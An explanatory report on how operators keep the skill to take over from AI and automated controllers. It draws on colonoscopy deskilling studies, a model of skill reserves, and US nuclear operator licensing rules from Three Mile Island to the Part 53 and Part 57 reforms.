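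In other ways, operators who oversee AI are worse off than pilots. The Air France autopilot disconnected and sounded an alarm when the speed readings disagreed, so the crew knew immediately that they had to take over. An AI that relies on a faulty sensor may keep running without any alarm. Airline pilots also routinely fly by hand, even if only for seconds after each takeoff. When an AI runs a distillation column day and night, its operators get no such regular practice, so managers have to schedule it.

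Simulators are also harder to arrange for plants than for airlines. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so the cost of a simulator can be shared, but many plants are one of a kind. Plants that train their AI on a simulator, as the one at Yokkaichi did, have already paid for much of the work. Engineers would still have to add a realistic control panel and a range of faults before operators could use the simulator to practise running the plant themselves.

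## Doctors using AI in colonoscopy, and how much skill to keep in reserve

None of the pilot studies tested the same airline pilots before and after automation arrived. Researchers in Poland came closer with doctors who look for adenomas, noncancerous growths on the lining of the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors find adenomas by colonoscopy, an examination with a flexible camera, and can remove them before they become dangerous. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. This rate is a widely accepted measure of performance because higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

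### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres that introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The AI marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen as the camera moves. Because the centres were in a trial, the AI switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

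The team compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). That is six fewer patients in every hundred, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

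This is the closest available measurement of what happens to unaided skill after routine use of AI, because it covers real patients and an outcome that matters to them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, about three percentage points more than on the days without it. They had done at least as well before they had AI, so comparing only those days overstates its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials have overstated the benefit in this way, because exposure to AI may have weakened the skills of the doctors in the comparison group too.

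That probably does not explain the whole benefit. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, which compared 42 facilities that had AI with 97 that did not. Detection was higher with AI at every level of skill. Doctors at the facilities without AI could hardly have come to depend on it.

### Other explanations for the fall

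The researchers could not randomly assign patients to the months before or after the AI arrived, so something else that changed that winter might explain the drop in adenoma detection. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which could explain some of the drop because the doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and only 15% of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men and more had sedation, both of which would normally raise the rate. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. They could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

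The number of procedures also rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload probably rose less than the number of procedures it counted. But patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier ones in ways nobody recorded, and the team accepts that the change could have affected the results.

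Some of the fall may also have been chance. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, about 12 percentage points. Unusually good results over three months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Still, the rate fell at all four centres.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might simply have changed their habits. The study's figures support his doubt. The doctors did 648 unaided diagnostic colonoscopies after the AI arrived, only 18% fewer than before, so they were still practising regularly. A change in attention seems a more likely explanation than a loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping them.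 They had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have settled the question.

A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor has lost skill or has stopped looking as hard. An employer would need to know which it was, because retraining is a poor remedy for inattention in doctors who still have the skill.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the study's results more favorably in a letter with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They think that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other work, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this "skill reallocation" unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data offer a little support for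 this interpretation, since the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a real change in either direction.

In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues, three of the study's researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and said the field needs clinical trials to find out whether the effect is real. Their caution about the result seems justified.

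### Later studies

A prospective trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted all polyps of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not they were adenomas, because doctors can record these without waiting for a laboratory. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

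| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI than before it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That interval includes a modest loss, but not one as large as the 31% estimated in Poland. The result for the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

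The two studies may both be right, because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors still had AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. The AI also had not measurably helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it much.

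An override is more like the Polish situation, because an operator who takes over a dosing pump was relying on the AI a minute earlier and will not have had months to get back into the habit of checking the water.

A Japanese study also found no decline. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors did 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving without the AI, and the others did not change significantly. *Endoscopy*'s editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the AI's developers were on the research team. Doctors can also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill from using AI.

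Researchers also dispute whether the detection rate still measures what matters. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI but only 0.7% with it, and suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across. Because AI mainly helps with small growths, the team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. This is plausible, but a hospital that judges its doctors by how many patients they find any adenoma in could still miss a decline in finding the dangerous ones.

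None of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens to people who rely on a system for most of a career. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used non-AI automated software for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Mori told Lenharo there is no established solution to deskilling.

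### Why a better AI can leave weaker staff

Employers decide how much unaided practice their staff get. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, model this decision for an organisation in which people and an AI both check work for the same kind of error. In their main example, the organisation bears the full cost of every missed error and knows that skills fade, but it still lets them fade if the AI is good enough.

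While the AI is working, better-trained staff help mainly by catching errors that the AI and less-trained staff would both miss. A weak AI leaves many such errors, so the training prevents a good deal of harm. As the AI becomes nearly perfect, the same training prevents almost no harm but costs just as much. The organisation therefore cuts back on practice and training, and its staff become less able to work without the AI.

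To put this in symbols, the model uses the sensitivity index *d′* from the vigilance experiments. Its square has the convenient property that independent pieces of evidence add up:

*d′² = B + K + G*

Here *B* is the evidence available to people without special training, *K* is what the staff's skill adds, and *G* is what the AI adds, which in the example is zero when it fails. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of good cases, the chance of missing an error is

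*m = Φ(1.645 − √(B + K + G))*

where *Φ* turns a distance along the bell curve into a probability. More evidence of any kind lowers *m*, but each further unit lowers it by less. Skill and AI enter the formula only through their sum, so a better AI uses up part of the improvement that skill would have brought:

*∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0*

The inequality means that extra skill reduces misses by a smaller amount as the AI improves. The formula gives these detection rates when *B* is 0.25 and the staff's skill rises from 1 to 2:

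| AI | Detection at *K* = 1 | Detection at *K* = 2 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off (*G* = 0) | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 |
| Weakest (*G* = 2.25) | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 |
| Best (*G* = 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 |

Skill helps most when the AI is off, but the organisation has to invest in it beforehand. In the example, an AI that works in one period has a 3% chance of being down in the next. The extra unit of skill raises expected detection in the next period by about 9.5 points with the weakest AI (0.97 × 9.4 + 0.03 × 14.3) and by only 0.6 points with the best.

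Gan and Gan then let the organisation choose its practice and training over many periods. The table shows what happens when the AI fails after working for a long time. "Practice kept" is the share of routine work that staff still do for practice.

| AI | Practice kept | Skill (*K*) | Detection while the AI works | At first failure | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
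| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with invented parameters and periods of no fixed length, and nobody has measured such rates in a real organisation. The mechanism matters more than the numbers. When the AI fails, the organisation with the best AI has the least skilled staff, and they need time to rebuild their skills. Rebuilding them later would be little help if a power grid had collapsed in the first period.

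### Is the organisation making a mistake?

Over a long history that includes failures, the organisation with the best AI misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. An owner who wants to miss the fewest errors should therefore buy the better AI and accept that staff will be worse at working without it.

That conclusion depends on errors being equally common whether or not the AI is working. At a waterworks, a flood might cause the dosing AI to fail and also make the right dose harder to choose. Errors would then be concentrated in the periods when staff work without the AI. During those periods, the organisation with the best AI misses 41.3% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 23.0%. An intruder could do even more damage by choosing when to act, because the organisation with the best AI misses 78.5% of errors at the start of a failure that follows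 a long working spell.

A company may also bear only part of the harm it causes. If a waterworks sends out badly treated water, for example, its customers suffer most of the damage. In the model, an organisation using the intermediate AI detects 23% of errors at the first failure if it bears 30% of the harm, compared with 50% if it bears all of it.

A regulator could respond by setting a minimum level of skill, such as being able to detect half of all errors without the AI. For an organisation that bears all the harm, this adds nothing to the cost with the two weaker AIs, because it would keep that much skill anyway. With the best AI, the minimum adds about 15%, but the total is still much lower than with either weaker AI, so the organisation could pay for the minimum out of the savings. This seems a good argument for imposing the minimum when an organisation installs the AI, while it still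 has staff who can meet it.

### Working out the reserve

Even if a company retrains its staff when the AI fails, they will continue to lose skill until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill the staff would need at the start.

Suppose the staff need a skill of 1 to meet the detection target, they lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training doesn't help until four periods after the AI fails. They have to make four rounds of decisions with the skill they already have, one when the AI fails and one in each of the next three periods.

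| Periods since the failure | Skill if they start at 1 | Skill if they start at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

Staff who start with exactly enough skill fall below the target after one period. To have 1 left in the last round, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. More generally, if a share *q* of skill survives each period, new training counts after *L* periods, and the target requires a skill of *K\**, the starting skill must be at least

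*K\* ÷ q^(L − 1)*

The exponent is *L* − 1 because the staff have lost nothing yet when they make the first decision. The reserve needed grows quickly as training takes longer. With the same 10% loss, training that took 12 periods would require a starting skill of about 3.19 (1 ÷ 0.9¹¹).

The company can keep less skill in reserve if trainees are already in training. If they add 0.1 in each period, they exactly replace the loss, and a starting skill of 1 is enough. Running a plant by hand may also restore the operators' skill, which would reduce the reserve needed. The calculation doesn't include this effect, so it is probably too strict for a waterworks that runs by hand for weeks, and about right for work that is too rare to provide much practice.

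### When the argument fails

A more accurate AI gives a company a reason to neglect people's skill only if those people contribute while the AI is working. A pure standby crew matters only after the AI has failed, so a better AI would not by itself make the crew's skill less valuable. The company might still neglect the crew because failures are rare, but not because the AI had become more accurate.

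People and AI can also make each other more useful. An AI that flags a strange vibration in a pump may be of little use without a mechanic who can interpret it, and in that case a better AI is a reason to train more mechanics. In the model, this can happen when the organisation tolerates false alarms in less than about 2.3% of good cases and detects fewer than half of the errors. Even with so few false alarms, a better AI reduces the investment in skill if it can detect at least half of the errors without trained staff. Most owners would probably not give much responsibility to an AI that couldn't.

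The model also assumes that everyone knows when the AI has failed. Even highly skilled operators can't use their skill if they don't know it is needed, as FirstEnergy's alarms in Ohio show. The model also leaves out the time operators need to work out what the plant is doing.

The Polish study is weak evidence for this mechanism, because the doctors had hardly cut back on unaided practice. To test it, Gan and Gan propose giving an AI checker to teams in random order and repeatedly measuring their unaided skill. This would also address the main objection to the Polish study, since some teams would still be working without AI while others used it.

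### Testing staff with the AI switched off

An organisation can estimate most of these quantities without waiting for a failure by testing staff on cases where it knows the right answer, including some with errors, and hiding the AI's output from them. A waterworks, for example, could use recordings from 200 past shifts, half of them with a known dosing fault. It should count false alarms as well as missed faults, as in the vigilance experiments.

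Suppose the operators catch 50 of the 100 faults and wrongly flag 5 of the 100 normal shifts. Their *d′* is 1.645, and its square is 2.71. If people without the specialist training score 0.25 on the same scale, the operators' skill is 2.46, the same as in the intermediate row of the illustration. To catch 90% of faults at the same rate of false alarms, they would need a skill of 8.31, about 3.4 times as much. If they also had to last four periods while losing 10% each time, they would need about 11.4 at the start.

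The operators should then take a similar test with the AI on. If they now catch 91.1% of faults, *d′²* rises to about 8.96, so the AI has added 6.25. The organisation can compare this gain with the AI's score alone on the same cases. If that score is much higher than 6.25, either the operators are not making full use of the AI, perhaps because of automation bias, or the operators and the AI are relying on the same evidence. Repeating the AI's test on recent cases can also show whether it has become less accurate.

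To find out how quickly skill fades, managers would repeat the unaided test and record each person's practice and training between tests. Records of how long new staff take to become competent give a reasonable estimate of the delay before training helps. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals audit doctors' performance separately with and without AI and schedule periods of practice with the AI off.

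The main difficulty is getting enough cases. With 100 faults and 100 normal shifts, the standard error of *d′²* is about 0.8. That is precise enough to show that operators with 2.46 are far from the 8.31 they need, but not to detect the 0.37 they would lose in one period without practice in the illustration. A small waterworks would have to combine results from several plants or leave longer between tests, so it might discover a decline only after it had become serious. The recordings also need to include unfamiliar conditions, because the AI is most likely to fail in them.

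If staff test far below the target, the organisation has other remedies besides training. It can tell them to intervene on weaker suspicions during a failure. In the model, accepting false alarms on 20% of good cases instead of 5% raises detection at the first failure from 21.5% to 50.6% for the organisation with the best AI. An organisation can also install a second, independent check, or delay decisions until help arrives. Operators who can safely stop the process for a day need less skill in reserve than people who have to keep a power grid running.

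## Nuclear reactor operators: training and recent practice required by law

A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat and needs cooling long afterwards, so operators may need their skills even after a successful shutdown. US law sets out how they must train, how often they must work and how they prove that they are still competent. Much of this law dates from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which the automatic equipment worked roughly as it should and operators overrode it.

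### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure of the cooling water stuck open, and water escaped for more than two hours.

A lamp on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. No instrument measured the valve's position directly. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The level was rising because the pressure had fallen so far that water was boiling elsewhere in the system, but the operators believed it meant the reactor had plenty of water. Their training had stressed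 never letting the pressuriser fill completely, so within about five minutes they cut back the flow from the emergency pumps, which had started automatically.

Falling pressure combined with a rising water level was a sign of an open valve at the top of the pressuriser. The high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve was another, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators had a reason to dismiss that reading. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell far behind. At 6:22, after a newly arrived supervisor had looked at the readings, the crew closed a second valve in the same pipe and stopped the leak. By then the fuel was overheating, and about half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

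A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that human failures had turned a minor incident at Three Mile Island into a major accident. It put much of the blame on the operators' training, their procedures and the layout of the control room. The simulator they had trained on could not reproduce what they faced during the accident. A relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had cut back the emergency water too, but nobody passed a clear warning on to Three Mile Island.

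The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, then required changes to control rooms and training. Plants added instruments that show whether relief valves are open and how close the cooling water is to boiling. An engineer joined each shift to advise the crew. New emergency procedures set out how to respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before anyone knows the cause. A safe holding action of this kind would have helped the crew of Air France 447.

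In 1982 Congress directed the NRC to set requirements for simulator training and retesting. The resulting rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), known as Part 55, still apply, with amendments. No US commercial reactor has had a meltdown since 1979. Better training and better equipment probably both helped, but meltdowns are too rare to separate their effects.

### Becoming a licensed operator

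Plants usually recruit people with at least a high-school education and some years of experience in power plants or on naval reactors. Initial training typically takes 18 months to two years. Before applying for a licence, a trainee must make at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity (its tendency to gain or lose power), at the plant or on a simulator.

The usual simulator copies the control room of the trainee's own plant and has to respond to faults as that plant would. If trainees use it for their five changes, it must also model the fuel most recently loaded into the reactor. The plant's owner must keep testing the simulator and correcting any discrepancies.

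The written examination draws on 14 subjects, from reactor physics to emergency procedures. Senior operators, who direct the others, can face questions on seven more. Candidates also take an operating test, partly on the simulator and partly during a walk through the plant. The plant may write the examinations, but the NRC has to approve them. A candidate who fails can reapply after two months, after six months following a second failure, and after two years following each later one.

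An operator's licence lasts six years and covers only the facility named in it. A doctor examines each operator every two years. California's SB 833, by comparison, would have required one employee per agency to take an annual course.

A separate rule requires a single operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. Filling these four posts around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 17 people working 40 hours each, before any leave or training. To limit fatigue, the Code of Federal Regulations also sets requirements including a break of at least 34 hours in any nine-day period. This should help operators arrive alert, but it does not prevent the vigilance decrement during a shift.

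### The skills tested, and the ones AI would add

Part 55 lists 13 abilities, and examiners choose a sample of them for the operating test. Most of the abilities that matter for an override fall under five headings, and each would be somewhat harder with an AI controller.

| Skill | What a reactor operator must do | What an AI controller would add |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing instruments | Judge what the readings signify | Check the AI's inputs against readings it does not use |
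| Diagnosing | Identify alarms and choose a remedy | Tell a fault in the plant from a fault in the AI |
| Following emergency procedures | Keep to written procedures and licence limits | Know which steps assume that the AI is off |
| Taking manual control | Change the reactor's power by hand, including in emergencies | Confirm that the AI has stopped acting, and later return control safely |
| Working in a crew | Carry out an assigned role with colleagues | Tell everyone which functions the AI still controls |

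The last column is a proposal, since Part 55 does not mention AI. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, engineers at the consultancy Mott MacDonald, examine the handover between AI and people in more detail in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (2025). They expect AI and people to share control of reactors in the long term, and consider the moment of takeover one of the main barriers to doing so safely.

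The paper examines how each step of a handover could become dangerous if a person or the AI did it wrongly, too early, too late or not at all. A person might keep watching for a warning sign that has already appeared, or take over without knowing what state the plant is in. The AI might ask for help only after the process has reached a critical phase, concentrate on a less important task, or treat sensor noise as a real signal. The paper does not estimate how often any of these failures would occur.

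Mascherona and colleagues suggest that people should take over on defined triggers, such as the plant leaving the conditions the automation was designed for. Operators can recognise this only if someone has written those conditions down. Suppose engineers have tested a dosing AI on water of up to 300 units of turbidity and at temperatures down to 2°C. Software can easily raise an alarm at 350 units. Water at 280 units and 3°C is harder to notice, because each reading is within its limit but the engineers may never have tested the two together. Operators would need to know which combinations the engineers tested, and to practise on some untested ones.

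### Keeping the licence active

To keep a licence active, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter in a post that requires the licence, with responsibility for its duties. This is 56 or 60 hours, roughly a ninth of a full-time workload. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague's direction, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. Grid operators' certificates, by contrast, depend mainly on an examination and training hours.

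These minimums cost a nuclear plant very little, because somebody has to fill the post anyway. One post has 182 twelve-hour shifts in a 91-day quarter, enough to keep 36 people active. Bringing an inactive operator back costs more. At an assumed $100 an hour for the operator's time, the required 40 hours cost $4,000.

The shift rule also requires less practice than it may seem to. A reactor can run at steady power for months, so an operator can meet the minimum mostly by watching. And because the rule counts shifts by calendar quarter, someone who worked five shifts in the first days of January and five in the last days of June would stay active despite more than five months away from the controls. The shifts mainly preserve familiarity with the plant and its current condition, which Bainbridge thought operators needed before they could take over.

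Operators practise handling faults in a separate requalification programme, which repeats at least every two years and includes a written examination and an annual operating test. Part 55 lists 27 manoeuvres and faults for them to practise, on a simulator where the plant itself is unsuitable. They must practise 12 every year, including start-up, shutdown and loss of coolant. One of the loss-of-coolant exercises covers water at its boiling point, a condition that the crew at Three Mile Island misread. They must practise the other 15 every two years, including a malfunction of an automatic control system and a failure of the nuclear instruments. Those two would probably belong on the annual list for an operator who oversees AI.

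The NRC can let a plant replace the standard list of exercises with a programme based on an analysis of its operators' jobs, so the exercises vary between plants. This flexibility is sensible as long as the analysis includes faults that nobody at the plant has encountered.

The annual operating test is a better guide to unaided skill than a count of shifts, because operators have to show what they can do. Simulators seem a reasonable substitute for practice on the plant. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But the test shares a weakness with any announced drill, which is that operators expect a fault.

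### A transfer to manual that never happened

On the evening of 25 April 2010, Unit 1 of Arkansas Nuclear One was running at about 20% power after refuelling. The detectors outside the core showed about 30%, so technicians were going to correct them. An automatic system used the same detectors to position the control rods, which lower the reactor's power when inserted into the core and raise it when withdrawn. The procedure therefore required an operator to switch the rod controls to manual before the technicians started.

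*IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event* (Beaulieu, 2010) includes a draft of the NRC's notice to plant owners, which quotes a conversation between a technician and a control room operator. The technician said, "We are ready to place ICS to manual", referring to the integrated control system. The operator replied, "ICS is in manual", but the rod controls were still in automatic. When the technicians adjusted the detectors, the system withdrew the rods for about 38 seconds, presumably because the lower reading looked like a loss of power.

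The protection system then shut the reactor down before the operators had time to finish working out why the rods were moving. One of the system's four channels had tripped on high power and another on high pressure in the cooling water, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 27, 2010* (2010). Indicated power had reached 49.55%, just under the 50% setting for a shutdown. All the rods went in, and the plant did not need its emergency water supply.

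More practice in moving rods by hand would not have helped, since nobody tried to move them that way. The technician could have been making a request or an announcement, and the operator could have been describing something already done or about to be done. The draft notice lists the causes as a failure to follow the procedure, miscommunication, the lack of a prior briefing and weak supervision. The NRC's *Information Notices* (2011) give 31 January 2011 as the date of the final version.

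A crew can avoid this mistake with fairly little effort. The operator could read the switch's position aloud, and the technicians could wait until a second person had confirmed it on the display. The check matters more when an AI controls several processes. At Hwaseong, for example, "the AI is off" could mean that it is off for dosing alone or for all eight processes.

The same notice describes three other events, which suggest what the licensing system does well and what it misses. At River Bend in Louisiana in 2008, an operator read out the wrong target for a control rod and moved six rods too far. A second operator was there to check each step, but he could not easily see the plan, which lay on the first operator's lap, and he caught the error only during the seventh withdrawal. A second person adds little if the job is set up so that he must rely on what the first one says.

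In 2003, the chain reaction at the Callaway nuclear plant in Missouri died away during a shutdown, and almost two hours passed before the operators inserted the control rods to keep it from restarting. They had trained for the shutdown just beforehand, but only down to 10% power, and the problem occurred below that level.

Practice worked better at Diablo Canyon in California in 2009. The crew rehearsed a power reduction on the simulator, then began the real one with an outdated draft of the plan. After two hours an operator noticed that the plant was not behaving as the simulator had, and called the engineer, who supplied the right version. The rehearsal had taught the operator what to expect from the plant, which someone who has only seen an AI run a process may not know.

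### Reactors meant to be safe without operators

For some reactors, new US rules instead require a design that stays safe if nobody acts. The NRC finalised Part 53, a set of rules for advanced reactors, in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that officials expect it to make licensing faster and less burdensome. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* applies one of two sets of staffing rules to each plant, depending on whether the plant's safety relies on people.

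K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that plants that rely on people still need individually licensed operators, but their owners can use analysis to propose how many. It adds that Part 53 lets reactors change their output automatically in response to outside signals, which the older rules forbid. Owners must ensure that these changes do not endanger safe operation.

A plant that does not rely on people for safety is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria for this status. The plant must meet its safety limits without human action, and its risk analysis must show the same for every event it considers. No safety function may depend on an action assigned to people. Plausible human errors must not disable the safety features, and equipment failures must not plausibly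 require anyone to operate those features by hand. The plant must not need important human actions even as an additional layer of defence. For example, a plant might meet these criteria if its coolant circulates by natural convection and its fuel can withstand the heat that remains after a shutdown.

The NRC does not individually license the operators at these plants. They work under a general licence, and the plant trains and examines them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires them to practise on the plant or a simulator, and to stop work if they fail a retest until they have passed. It sets no minimum number of shifts. The plant proposes how often to retest operators and how they will stay proficient, and the NRC approves the training and examination programmes.

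The operators also keep one override, which is to shut the reactor down. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires them to monitor a fuelled reactor continually and be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they are. The same rule requires direct indication of relief-valve positions, 47 years after Three Mile Island. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* lists evaluating emergency conditions and sending staff to deal with them among operators' duties.

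| | Large power reactors (Part 55) | Research reactors and other non-power reactors (Part 55) | Self-reliant plants (Part 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's licence | Individual | Individual | General |
| Minimum practice per quarter | 56 or 60 hours on shift | 4 hours | Set by the plant's programme |
| Supervised time before returning | 40 hours | 6 hours | Set by the plant's programme |
| Operating test | Every year | Every year | Examination at an interval the NRC approves |

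The NRC has also proposed Part 57, for very small reactors that a manufacturer could build in large numbers. A design would qualify if the reactor held no more than 10 tonnes of fuel and an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, roughly three years of natural background radiation in the United States. The agency asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The blogger genathekernel, in *NRC Part 57*, reads the proposal as making it possible for a single licensed operator to run a whole fleet remotely.

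The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) estimates that the proposal would save industry and the agency between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on the discount rate. This estimate covers the whole licensing framework, so it does not show what employing fewer operators would save. A May 2025 presidential order called for such a framework and set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule.

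### Practised operators or a plant that needs none?

Three Mile Island is a good argument for the new approach. The emergency pumps started correctly, but the operators cut them back. A plant with safety features that no plausible mistake can disable would have been protected from this error. Fading skills would also be much less of a problem, since nobody would have to remember how to cool the core. Passive cooling in effect extends Bainbridge's advice on fast failures to slower ones.

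A remote mine or a small town also could not easily employ 17 licensed operators for a reactor that produces a few megawatts. POWER Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that uncertain regulation drives investors elsewhere. It also reports that the NRC's head of advanced reactors considers the risk of these small reactors closer to that of research reactors than of large plants. If that is right, requiring the same staff for small reactors as for large plants would make little sense.

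The main objection is that a plant is self-reliant only in the events its designers analysed. Nobody had prepared the crew at Three Mile Island for a stuck valve combined with a misleading lamp. Passive safeguards can cover many failures that nobody anticipated, because hot coolant rises whatever caused the heat. But Mascherona and colleagues argue that they cannot deal with every accident. If an unexpected event did require a person to act, that person might have had no recent practice.

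A remote operator responsible for several reactors may face more than one emergency at the same time. If one operator oversees 20 small reactors, and each needs attention for one hour a year at independent times, the chance that another reactor needs help during a given emergency hour is only about 0.2% (19 ÷ 8,760). But a storm, a cyberattack or a faulty software update could affect all 20 at once. The operator, who might have no working connection to any of them, would then depend on the reactors staying safe without help, as their designers claimed they would.

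The new approach seems reasonable for a small reactor that meets the five criteria, and it is better than keeping a nominal operator who cannot do the job. It gives little reason to remove people from plants where AI performs the safety functions, because an AI controller, unlike convection, can fail in conditions its training data did not cover.

This approach also works only where stopping is safe. The criteria concern radiation, so a reactor that shuts down and stays cool meets them even if a hospital loses its electricity. A waterworks could borrow part of the idea with an independent turbidity meter that closes the outlet when the treated water is too cloudy. This would protect people from a bad dose, but only until the stored water ran out.

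### Could a waterworks afford the nuclear model?

A small waterworks could not afford to copy this system in full. Staffing four posts around the clock while one crew trains would take about 20 people. At an assumed $100,000 each, including benefits, that is $2 million a year, or $2 per resident in a city of a million and $200 per resident in a town of 10,000. Most community water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 people.

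The practice requirement is much cheaper than the crew. Suppose the town has six operators, and each runs the plant without AI for one 8-hour shift a month while a colleague watches. The operators would be at work anyway, so the extra cost is the colleagues' 576 hours a year. At $50 an hour, that is $28,800, or $2.88 per resident. Each operator would get 24 hours of practice a quarter, less than half of the minimum for a power reactor, but they would spend all of it doing the work by hand, which the nuclear rule does not require. The town would also have to pay for any extra chemicals and choose days when the source water was fairly stable.

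The research-reactor rules are a precedent for matching the amount of required practice to the hazard. A regulator could require a few hours of practice a quarter at a waterworks with several days of stored water, and much more at one that supplies a large city directly.

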